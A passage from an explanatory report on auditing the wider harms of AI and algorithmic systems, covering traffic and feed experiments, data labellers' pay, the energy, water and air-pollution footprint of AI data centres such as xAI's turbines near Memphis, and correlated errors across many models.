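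As a remedy, Kulynych and colleagues propose protective optimization technologies, which give affected people ways to counter a system from outside. One of their cases is Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City. The app Waze sent so many drivers through Leonia that the town briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues modelled the road network and calculated on which streets the town should slow traffic, for example with speed bumps. In the model, Waze began sending drivers through the town when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles per hour. Increasing the driving time on selected streets by 75% would keep these drivers out until highway traffic slowed to 19 miles per hour. But residents drive on the same streets, so their own journeys would also take longer.

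The effect on outsiders can also change with the number of users. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who follow an app's routes from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. In heavy traffic in Rome, four of the six services reduced carbon dioxide emissions at low levels of use but increased them above a certain level, by up to 9.1% for one service. In Milan, several services still cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them. A test on a small share of drivers couldn't reveal this difference between the cities.

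In the simulation, traffic also converged on fewer roads, mainly highways and other major routes, as more drivers followed the apps. An auditor who looked only for complaints about quiet side streets in places like Leonia could miss people living beside main roads that were already busy.

### Comparing whole places

To catch effects on outsiders, an auditor can introduce a change in some places and not in others, and measure outcomes for everyone who lives in either. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used a refined version of this design to study a French programme that helped young, educated people find work. For each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly chose what share of job seekers to help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each market to help.

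With this design, researchers can compare people who got no help in a town where many others did with people in a town where nobody did. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains didn't last and came partly from taking jobs that job seekers outside the programme would otherwise have got, so the net benefit was very small. An auditor could use the same design to study a tool that writes job applications, since its users may get more interviews only because other applicants get fewer.

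Researchers can also alternate between two versions of a system across a whole city. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment that Google ran in ten US cities over six months. Google Maps alternated from day to day between its usual routing and a version that steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each city. Fewer than 2% of trips got a different route. Median speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that took the diverted traffic.

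People without the app also benefited, which an ordinary product test would not have recorded. But an average across roads can hide a street that got worse, and speed measurements don't capture noise. The experiment also tested a change meant to reduce congestion for everyone, so it doesn't show how the app's usual routing affects a neighbourhood.

*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) compares the drawbacks of these designs. Randomising by area makes the results less precise, because a million users in 20 cities give the auditor only 20 places to compare. Randomising clusters of connected users has the same drawback, and it works only if the clusters stay fairly stable. Alternating over time is less effective when effects carry over from one period to the next. For example, if an app's new routes cause shops on a street to close, the shops stay closed on the days when the app uses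 its old routes.

When a randomised experiment isn't possible, an auditor can compare how a place changes after people adopt the system with how a similar place changes without it. Suppose traffic on one street rises from 400 to 700 cars an hour after a navigation app becomes popular, while traffic on a similar street that the app doesn't route drivers along rises from 400 to 500. If traffic on both streets would otherwise have grown by the same amount, the app accounts for about 200 of the 300 extra cars an hour.

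*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that evaluators who make such comparisons also report earlier trends and any change in the population. Population change is especially important for communities. If the residents who most dislike the noise move away, a later survey may find residents of the street more contented than before, even though many of the original residents fared badly.

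### Experiments on social media feeds

Political hostility is another harm that can reach people who never use the product. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different feeds would reduce it. The researchers recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. From September 2024 to February 2025, a randomly chosen group kept the platforms' normal feeds, while the others got one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

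The researchers measured affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. On a 100-point scale, the alternative feeds reduced this gap by an average of 1.5 points relative to the normal feeds. That is a very small change in any one person, but the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so a reduction of this size would undo about two and a half years of growth. On a broader index that also covered friendships with people from the other party, the reduction was 0.027 standard deviations. They found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

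The participants' friends, and the politicians and journalists they followed, mostly still had normal feeds. Stray and colleagues therefore can't estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect a larger effect, because people would adapt their posts to what the new feed rewards. This is plausible, but to test it a platform would have to change the feeds of whole regions or clusters of connected users.

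Another experiment shows why turning a system off may not reveal the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users in 2023 to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative views on policy and current events. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this partly to users continuing to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm.

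An auditor who only switched the algorithm off might wrongly conclude that it had never influenced anyone. Neither switching it on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarisation, and a change in political opinion isn't a harm in itself, so the auditor would also need a criterion for judging whether the result was harmful.

### Asking the people affected

An experiment can reveal only the effects that somebody thought to measure. Interviews can uncover others, because residents know about problems such as a blocked ambulance or a closed shop before researchers do. A human rights impact assessment makes this inquiry more systematic. Assessors start from internationally recognised rights, consult people whose rights the company may affect, and rank the harms by how grave they are, how many people they reach and how hard they are to remedy.

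In 2017, a military campaign in Myanmar drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hate speech against them had spread on Facebook, which commissioned an assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR concluded that Facebook had become useful to people who wanted to incite violence, but acknowledged that nobody fully understood how posts were related to violence offline. Facebook agreed that it hadn't done enough to prevent this use of its platform.

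A test of user satisfaction would not have found the problem, because a Rohingya family could lose its home without ever having used Facebook, and the people who posted the hate speech may have been satisfied with it. But the assessment came after the violence, and interviews could not establish how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook.

In a community-led audit, the people affected help choose the question and collect the evidence. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) include affected communities among the groups that can carry out independent audits, and they criticise the EU AI Act for not giving researchers and civil society a right of access to models and data.

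Communities can sometimes get round this by pooling their own records. Researchers built a tool called FairFare with a union of ride-hailing drivers in Colorado and described it in 2025. It collects drivers' trip data and estimates how much of each fare the platform keeps. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed more than 76,000 trips, and organisers reported that the results helped pass a state transparency law. The drivers use the platform's app themselves, so they aren't strictly third parties, but residents could similarly pool traffic counts or noise readings.

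Evidence from such projects is often detailed but not representative. The 76,000 trips give a good picture of what the platform kept from those 45 drivers, but drivers who work with a union may differ from the rest. Interviews have the same weakness. If a tenants' group introduces an auditor to 30 residents and 24 of them complain about traffic, the auditor has good evidence of a problem but can't conclude that 80% of the neighbourhood is affected. That would require a random sample of households, preferably including some that have moved away. Community leaders may also overlook people with less influence, such as recent migrants. An auditor can use interviews to find out which harms to look for, then a survey to estimate how common they are.

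### Data labellers and content moderators

Some of the people an AI system harms, such as data labellers and content moderators, work on it but are not employed by its developer. Moderators may have to look at violent or abusive material for hours a day. A labour audit of a contractor would examine pay, working hours, contracts, health and safety, and workers' freedom to complain or join a union. For moderators, it should also cover how much disturbing material they see and whether they get psychological support. Auditors can use wage and safety laws as criteria, as well as the labour standards in the contractor's agreement with the developer.

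The auditor has to compare the contractor's records with what workers report. Suppose a contractor pays 5 cents for each labelled image and calculates that someone who labels 120 images an hour earns $6. If workers spend 20 minutes of each hour waiting for tasks or redoing rejected ones without pay, they label only 80 images and earn $4. With a legal minimum of $5 an hour, the contractor's calculation shows compliance although the workers are underpaid.

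Testing the finished model reveals none of this. Outsiders would need the developer to disclose facts such as how many labellers worked on which tasks and in which countries. But Reuel and colleagues gave developers' reports a score of zero on this topic for all 33 models in their sample released between April and September 2025.

Journalists and researchers can interview data labellers, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from talking, and a labeller may not know whose model the work is for. Without a list of contractors and the number of people each employs, an outsider who finds 20 underpaid labellers can't tell whether they are an exception or typical of thousands. An auditor with the payroll and task logs could draw a random sample of workers and interview them away from their managers.

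## Measuring harm to the environment

Much of the environmental damage from an AI system happens at power stations, mines and chip factories, which an auditor can't examine by testing the finished model. The usual way to add it up is life-cycle assessment, which estimates what a product takes from the environment and releases into it, from raw materials to disposal. For a chatbot, it has four steps:

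1. Choose the functional unit, the amount of service to which every figure refers. It might be one reply of 400 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.
2. Draw the system boundary, which decides which stages and equipment count.
3. Compile an inventory of what each stage uses and releases, such as electricity, water, metals and gases.
4. Convert the inventory into impacts. Greenhouse gases, for example, become an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide (CO₂e), according to how much each warms the climate over 100 years.

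Suppose a reply uses 1 watt-hour (Wh) of electricity from a grid that emits 300 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour. The electricity accounts for 0.3 grams. Making the server emitted two tonnes, and the server will produce 20 million replies before the company scraps it, which adds 0.1 grams per reply. If the company replaces the server after 10 million replies, the hardware's share doubles and the total rises from 0.4 to 0.5 grams, although the electricity meter shows no change. (The numbers are invented.)

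### Whose emissions they are

Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions by who controls the source. Direct emissions (Scope 1) come from equipment the company runs, such as a gas turbine. Purchased-energy emissions (Scope 2) come from generating the electricity the company buys. Supply-chain emissions (Scope 3) come from other companies' activities, such as making its chips.

The same emissions can fall into different categories for different companies. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays to use computing capacity at xAI's Colossus data centres near Memphis. Emissions from the gas turbines there are direct for the turbines' operator, but Anthropic could class its share as supply-chain emissions.

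There are also two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid where the data centre stands. Market-based accounting gives the company credit for clean electricity it has bought under contract. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts Google's 2024 average at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour under location-based accounting and 94 under market-based accounting. The market-based figure reflects Google's purchases of wind and solar power, but a contract with a distant wind farm does not reduce pollution for people who live beside a gas plant that supplies the data centre.

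### Google's prompt and Mistral's reply

Two developers have published detailed environmental footprints for their chatbots. Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the power used by the machines that served the Gemini assistant in May 2025. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle assessment of the company's Large 2 model, which the consultancy Carbone 4 carried out with support from the French environmental agency.

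| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | Median text prompt | Reply of 400 tokens |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.03 g CO₂e | 1.14 g CO₂e |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Electricity accounting | Market-based | Location-based |
| Making the hardware | Included | Included, partly from approximate data |
| Training | Excluded | In a separate total |
| Users' devices | Excluded | Excluded |

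By the reported figures, a Mistral reply causes 38 times as much warming as a Gemini prompt, but some of the gap is due to accounting. Google's figure consists of about 0.023 grams for electricity and 0.010 grams for hardware and direct emissions. At the location-based rate, electricity would account for 0.083 grams, which would raise the total to 0.093 grams and reduce the gap to about 12 times.

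The water figures differ even more. Google counts only the water its data centres consume, mostly for cooling, while Mistral's figure also covers upstream stages such as making the servers. Generating electricity can take far more water than cooling the computers. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports researcher Alex de Vries-Gao's calculation that Meta's indirect water use was about 24 times its direct use. Outsiders can't check whether the same ratio holds for Google, but if it did, a prompt would use about 6.5 mL. Peter Gleick, a water researcher, told Axios that holding technology companies accountable for power stations' water is "probably not totally fair", though he considers the question legitimate.

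The rest of both gaps could reflect different models, longer replies or less efficient machines. Google doesn't state the length of its median prompt, and it calculates the median in an unusual way. It works out the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the figure for the model that answers the middle prompt. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a small model that uses 0.24 Wh and 40% to a large one that uses 2 Wh. Google would report 0.24 Wh, although the average over all prompts is 0.94 Wh. The median fairly describes a typical prompt, but an auditor can't multiply it by the number of prompts to get the total energy used.

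Mistral separately reports that training and 18 months of use emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. Outsiders can't divide these amounts between training and use without knowing how many replies the model produced. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* also criticises Mistral for leaving out company-wide totals for energy and carbon.

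Mistral is unusual in reporting the depletion of metals and minerals. It converts them into an equivalent weight of antimony, a scarce element. By this measure, a kilogram of gold counts as much as about 15,000 tonnes of copper. The indicator measures scarcity, so a mine that poisons a village's water could score no worse than a clean one.

### From one prompt to a day's use

RTInsights' *AI Prompts are Real-Time Energy Pits* cites an estimate that ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day. If each used 0.24 watt-hours, like Google's median prompt, the total would be 600 megawatt-hours a day. That would emit about 56 tonnes of CO₂e at Google's market-based rate and 207 tonnes at its location-based rate, not counting hardware.

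The table shows how the daily total depends on what the auditor includes. The first two rows use Google's measurements, and the others add invented assumptions.

| What the auditor assumes | Calculation | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI chips count | 2.5 billion × 0.14 Wh | 350 MWh |
| Google's full boundary: chips, other computer parts, idle machines and cooling | 2.5 billion × 0.24 Wh | 600 MWh |
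| Idle machines use 0.10 Wh per prompt instead of 0.02 | 2.5 billion × 0.32 Wh | 800 MWh |
| Training took 50,000 MWh and the model serves for a year | 600 + 50,000 ÷ 365 | 737 MWh |
| The developer replaces the same model after three months | 600 + 50,000 ÷ 91 | 1,149 MWh |
| 1% of requests start an agent task that calls the model 200 times | 7.475 billion × 0.24 Wh | 1,794 MWh |

Agent tasks make the most difference here, and the estimate in the last row is probably too low because it assumes that each call is as short as a typical prompt. Brainpool AI, a software vendor, cites a Microsoft finding that using 15 times as many tokens for reasoning raises median energy use about 13-fold. For agents, energy per completed task is therefore a more useful functional unit than energy per prompt.

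Per-prompt figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Yet the latest reports from Google, Amazon and Microsoft show rising emissions and water use, according to Axios. Efficiency can improve while total harm grows, so an auditor needs both the footprint per task and the company's total.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

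Reuel and colleagues found that developers now publish less about environmental impact when they release a model. Outsiders therefore depend more on company-wide reports, which are hard to compare. Microsoft's 2026 report gives water and power figures for individual data centres for the first time. Amazon doesn't disclose how much electricity it consumes, and of the four largest companies only Meta reports the water used to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao ranked Meta first for transparency and Amazon last, although Amazon reports the best water efficiency.

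Even a complete company report may not list AI separately. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) quotes the energy researcher Eric Masanet as saying that most or all technology companies' reports have "no line item for AI". The same data centre might be used to train a model and to stream films. Faivre and Cen raise the harder case of a web search whose data the developer later uses to train a model. It is unclear whether to count that search as AI use.

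Companies that work almost entirely on AI had disclosed even less. Raimonde and Maxwell found that by August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had published no emissions figures. In November California began requiring companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. Marketplace reports that a federal appeals court upheld this requirement hours before the deadline but blocked the reports on supply-chain emissions due in 2027.

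The court's distinction matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing and, as Raimonde and Maxwell note, might class the resulting emissions as part of their supply chain. A developer that did so could comply with the remaining duty without reporting most of its emissions. The state can still appeal to the Supreme Court.

Outsiders have tried to fill the gap with estimates. Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm, launched the CLEER method in September 2026. It measures the energy use of open models, which anyone can run, and matches each closed model to open ones that perform similarly. The firm's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes by default that the electricity comes from gas generators at the data centre, which emit 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is nearly seven times Google's market-based rate, so the same energy use can yield very different carbon figures.

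Location alone can have a similar effect. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more...* (2026) puts emissions at about 0.4 grams for a request served in Sweden and 3.2 grams for the same request in Texas, on identical hardware. Berget AI, a Swedish provider, has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the differences between the grids are real.

### Existing demand and new demand

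All these footprints divide up emissions that have already happened. A town considering a new data centre instead wants to know how much emissions would rise if the company built it.

Suppose a grid gets 60% of its electricity from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which already run at full capacity, and 40% from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. If we ignore the small emissions from the nuclear and hydroelectric plants, the grid's average is 160 grams per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre uses 100,000 MWh a year, and only the gas plants can increase their output to supply it.

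| Method | Calculation | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average: the data centre's share of the grid's emissions | 100,000 MWh × 160 kg | 16,000 tonnes |
| Marginal: the extra emissions caused by the new demand | 100,000 MWh × 400 kg | 40,000 tonnes |

The average is the right figure for a company's annual report, because all customers' shares add up to the grid's total emissions. An auditor of a planning decision needs the marginal figure, which is the difference between the grid's emissions with and without the data centre. Over several years, the difference also depends on what the new demand leads others to build or keep open. It will be more than 40,000 tonnes if a utility postpones closing a coal plant, and less if the company pays for a solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built.

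The same baseline applies when a company says that its AI reduces emissions elsewhere, for example by shortening lorry routes. The auditor has to estimate what emissions would have been without the AI, and include the AI's own footprint in the emissions with it. Subtracting the company's average footprint from an optimistic forecast of savings mixes the two methods.

### Water, noise and electricity bills

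The harm from water use depends on the place and the season, whereas carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a company emits it. Google used 10.9 billion gallons of water in 2025 (Willison, 2026), but that total doesn't show whether any town ran short. Suppose a data centre uses one million litres a day on average but three million in hot weather, and the local supply has two million litres a day to spare in winter but one million in August. The town would be two million litres short on a hot August day, even though the data centre's average use never exceeds the spare supply in either season.

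An auditor should compare a data centre's daily water use with the local supply in the driest month. Water that the data centre returns may be available to others, but Elsworth and colleagues report that Google consumes about 80% of what it withdraws. Air cooling uses less water but more electricity, so a company can improve its local water figures while increasing its emissions. Google says that new data centres in places with high water stress will normally use air cooling, which is sensible if the extra electricity is clean.

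To assess noise, an auditor can place sound meters at nearby homes and compare night-time readings from before and after the data centre opens. The usual decibel scale gives little weight to low frequencies, so the meters should also record the low hum of fans and turbines. A survey of residents can show whether the noise disturbs their sleep.

The auditor has to separate the data centre's effect on electricity bills from other causes, such as fuel prices. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on power lines for a data centre, and the data centre pays $60 million of that. If 500,000 households cover the rest over ten years, each pays an extra $8 a year. The auditor needs the utility's cost records to calculate this, because a household's bill shows only the combined effect of all the causes.

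A data centre that buys all its power from the grid can still pollute the air, since most keep diesel generators for emergencies and have to test them. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that tests at one large site can emit up to 12 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. Turbines that run all day emit far more.

### The turbines around Memphis

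The most closely studied local case involves two data centres that xAI, now part of SpaceX, built near Memphis. The first, Colossus 1, opened in the southwest of the city in September 2024, partly powered by gas turbines. *'How come I can't breathe?'* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that the site had 35 turbines without the usual pollution controls or Clean Air Act permits. County officials maintained that the turbines didn't need permits, but in July 2025 they issued one for 15 of them, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

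Researchers disagreed about how much the first site had affected the air. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues entered xAI's reported emissions into a standard computer model and calculated an increase of about 1% in fine particles in two neighbourhoods, where levels were already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles after the opening. But University of Tennessee researchers, working at TIME's request, found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 79% next to the site and 9% in nearby Boxtown, although average levels had risen by only 3%.

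These findings are compatible because gas turbines emit much more nitrogen oxide than fine particles, and an average can hide short peaks. The first study also relied on xAI's own account of its emissions, so it would have missed any the company left out.

The city paid for air tests on two days in June 2025, which found no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants measured. MLK50 reported that the city's announcement called the results both "only a snapshot in time" and "definitive and reassuring". "Snapshot" is the better description. *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions* notes that the nearest testing point was two miles from the site and that the tests left out ozone. Testing for ozone near the turbines might not have revealed much anyway, because it forms gradually from other pollutants as they drift downwind.

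The evidence of harm is much stronger at the second site, Colossus 2, whose turbines stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 they had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center created a cross-state...* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide above the site. It compared readings from April to July 2026 with those from the same hours and days in the previous two years, and subtracted the levels in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away.

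Nitrogen dioxide near xAI's turbines had risen by about half. No other location among 656 in urban areas of the US had such an unusual increase. The pollution grew as xAI added turbines, and it spread downwind. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to account for the increase.

About 116,000 people live in the area with the clearest increase, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. Most are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line. The satellites measured all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the upper part of the lower atmosphere, not the concentration people breathe. Only ground-level monitors can show whether the air breaks the legal limit, and the nearest recently active one is 25 kilometres away.

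Qiang and colleagues calculated the turbines' emissions from their type, number and hours of operation, then modeled how the pollution spreads and forms fine particles. They estimated about 4.4 premature deaths a year, with damages of $49 million. A second model gave 6.0 deaths, and newer evidence on the effects of fine particles raised the first estimate to 8.5. None of these figures includes childhood asthma from nitrogen dioxide or the effects of ozone.

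The choice of baseline matters here too. Per unit of electricity, nitrogen oxides from the turbines do about 3.6 times as much damage to health as those from the extra grid power the turbines replace. When the researchers also counted sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the two sources did about equal damage, because coal plants supply some of the grid's power. The turbines may therefore do no more harm overall than the grid power they replace, but they shift some of it to people in Southaven and southern Memphis.

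Most of the damage is avoidable. About 98% of the fleet's nitrogen oxide emissions come from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of these gases from exhaust. Whether this treatment is worth its cost depends on what the calculation includes.

| Period | Damages counted | Benefit per $1 spent on new turbines |
|---|---|---|
| One year at the site | All states | About $0.18 |
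| 30 years of use | Mississippi only | $0.27–0.29 |
| 30 years of use | All states | $1.49–1.62 |

Mississippi classified the turbines as temporary, mobile equipment, which exempted them from the permits and emission limits of a power plant. An auditor who adopted that view would reject emissions treatment as too expensive. However, the turbines can move to another site and keep running for decades, and more than 80% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi.

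The civil rights organisation NAACP sued over 27 of the turbines in April 2026, alleging that xAI needed permits for them. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that a judge refused the US Justice Department's request to dismiss the case on constitutional grounds. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* adds that on 30 October the court also rejected the company's request to dismiss, along with its argument that the turbines are mobile. These rulings let the case proceed but don't settle whether xAI broke the law.

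The two sides also lack an agreed emissions figure. Tom's Hardware reports an allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while Qiang and colleagues estimate about 1,900 tonnes. Continuous measurements of the exhaust would help settle the question, but Mississippi doesn't require them for these turbines.

xAI is also building a permanent gas plant at Southaven. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) puts the health damages from its 41 planned turbines at $30–44 million a year. The centre commissioned the study and represents the NAACP in court, so an auditor should check the assumptions with particular care. The figure also can't simply be set beside the $49 million for the temporary turbines, because it covers different equipment and more kinds of illness.

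### Turning pollution into health costs

The same approach can cover a whole industry. In *Health-Informed Computing*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated the illness and death caused by air pollution from all US data centres. They calculated data centres' share of electricity use in each of 14 regions and attributed the same share of power plants' pollution to the data centres. They added emissions from backup generators, then used COBRA, a US Environmental Protection Agency model, to calculate how the pollution spreads, how many people it harms and the monetary cost of that harm.

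For deaths from fine particles, the model uses a formula of this kind:

extra deaths = usual deaths × (e^(β × increase in particles) − 1)

The increase is in micrograms per cubic metre, and β measures how dangerous the particles are. COBRA uses a low value of 0.00639 and a high one of 0.01133. In a county with 1,000 deaths a year, an increase of 0.1 micrograms would cause between 0.6 and 1.1 extra deaths.

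Han and colleagues estimate that data centres caused 433 deaths and $6.7 billion (range $5.0–8.3 billion) in health costs in 2023. They project costs of $11.7 billion in 2028 if demand grows slowly and $20.9 billion if it grows fast. The 2023 cost was about 1.3% of the health cost of all stationary fuel burning in the country. It averaged $47 per household, but was about seven times as much per household in the worst-affected county.

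Several assumptions could change these figures considerably:

- Backup generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, and generators in other states pollute at the same rate as Virginia's. If they emitted the full permitted amount, the 2023 total would rise to about $11.3 billion.
- Data centres cause an average share of each region's pollution. This suits an estimate of the existing burden, but a forecast for new data centres should use marginal emissions.
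- Power plants' emissions follow projections that take account of regulations only up to May 2018. Later changes could make the estimates too high or too low.
- The model covers every data centre, including those that do no AI work, and leaves out pollution from making chips.

The stated range reflects uncertainty about how pollution affects health, but not about these other assumptions. COBRA is also a screening tool for rough regional estimates. Han and colleagues warn against using their results to support or oppose a specific project, so a regulator deciding on a permit would need a detailed local model like those used in Memphis.

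A company's carbon figures don't reliably show how much its data centres harm people's health through air pollution. Han and colleagues simulated moving work between one company's 13 US data centres. Minimising carbon emissions cut them by 7.2% but raised health costs by 2.8%. Minimising health costs cut them by 26.3% and carbon emissions by 0.9%. Air pollution and carbon emissions therefore need separate measurements, whatever price an auditor later puts on a tonne of carbon.

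### Standards for auditors and data they lack

An auditor can use ISSA 5000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, to check environmental figures in a sustainability report. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and auditors may adopt it earlier. The standard covers limited and reasonable assurance and sets out how to plan the work, gather evidence and express a conclusion. It doesn't determine which emissions a company must count or how much pollution is acceptable, so the auditor needs another source for those criteria.

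Other standards provide part of that criterion. ISO 14040 and 14044 cover life-cycle assessment, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol covers carbon accounting. The French standards body AFNOR has published a method for "frugal AI", which Mistral followed. For local pollution, the auditor can use a permit or an air-quality limit. But the US Environmental Protection Agency assumes that fine particles can do harm even below the legal limit, so a data centre that meets the limit may still be making people ill.

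Rules for measuring AI's energy use are less settled. The AI Energy Score tests models on identical chips, which makes the models easy to compare, but it processes one request at a time and mainly counts the energy used by the chips. Elsworth and colleagues note that a commercial service handles many requests together and also uses energy for idle machines and cooling. For one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, two measurement methods gave results that differed by a factor of six. An auditor should therefore refuse to compare two models unless their developers used the same method and included the same sources of energy use.

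The auditor also needs information that only a few companies hold.

| Information | Who holds it | What outsiders can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per reply or agent task | Developer and data-centre operator | Tests on similar open models |
| Number of replies and agent tasks | Developer | Occasional public statements |
| Energy used in training | Developer and data-centre operator | Estimates from the number of chips and hours |
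| Energy used by idle machines | Data-centre operator | Assumptions |
| Emissions from making AI chips | Chip makers and their suppliers | Approximate figures for similar parts |
| Exhaust from turbines and generators | Data-centre operator | Permits, satellite data and gas deliveries |
| Daily water use at each site | Data-centre operator and water utility | Annual figures, where companies publish them |

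An auditor may lack the data to measure environmental harm even when the developer cooperates fully. Mistral had to approximate the impact of making its AI chips because no reliable life-cycle inventory for them existed. A developer that rents computing capacity may not know how long the data center's generators ran or how much water the site used in a given month. The data center's owner can refuse to share those records unless the lease gives the auditor access to them.

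## Harm caused by many systems together

Some harm comes from the combined decisions of many companies. The turbines near Memphis, by contrast, have one operator, and an auditor who measures an app's spillovers starts from one company's routes. When many companies contribute, an auditor who examines them one at a time may pass them all and miss the harm.

### Ten employers, one model

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject half of the qualified people who apply. If their decisions are independent, one employer's decision reveals nothing about the next one's. The chance that all ten reject the same person is then 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If all ten use the same model and it always gives the same answer, they all reject the same half. (The numbers are invented.)

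| How the employers decide | Qualified applicants each employer rejects | Qualified applicants all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 50% | 0.1% |
| Five share one model, and five share another that errs independently | 50% | 25% |
| All share one model | 50% | 50% |

If 100,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, the employers make 500,000 wrongful rejections in every row. About 98 people are rejected by all ten in the first row, and 50,000 are in the last. An auditor at any one employer sees the same error rate in every row. If the employer selects women and men at equal rates, it also passes the impact ratio test.

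### Measuring failure across a market

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to measure harm caused by many systems together. It records errors in a table with a row for each case and a column for each system, and defines a systemic failure as a case that every system gets wrong. It then compares the share of systemic failures with the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their error rates.

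The main data came from a record of how commercial AI services performed on eleven standard datasets from 2020 to 2022. The services recognised spoken commands, read emotions in faces or judged whether a text was positive, with three competing services for each task. On one set of recordings, the three speech services got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of cases wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of cases (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they all failed on 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, the three services failed on the same cases more often than independent errors would predict.

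Improvements to individual services did little to reduce the failures they all shared. When one service improved, cases that both its competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. Amazon's text service cut its error rate on one dataset by 2.5% in a year. It corrected 78 cases that all three services had failed, but made new mistakes on 78 others that its competitors also got wrong. An audit of Amazon alone would have found the lower error rate but missed these new shared failures.

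Some cases are harder than others, which makes any group of systems more likely to fail on the same ones. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty explains some of these shared failures, but it could explain all of them only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as the average.

People also fail on the same cases. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same images more than two AI models did. But the models' joint failures depended on skin colour. Compared with the rate expected if the models failed independently, joint failures were 8.2 percentage points higher for the darkest skin and 1.5 points lower for the lightest. The dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin colour. Replacing doctors with models might therefore reduce joint failures overall but concentrate them on patients with dark skin.

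### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Buying a different model from its competitors gives an employer only limited protection from the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more than 33% of the time. Still, more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had developed them.

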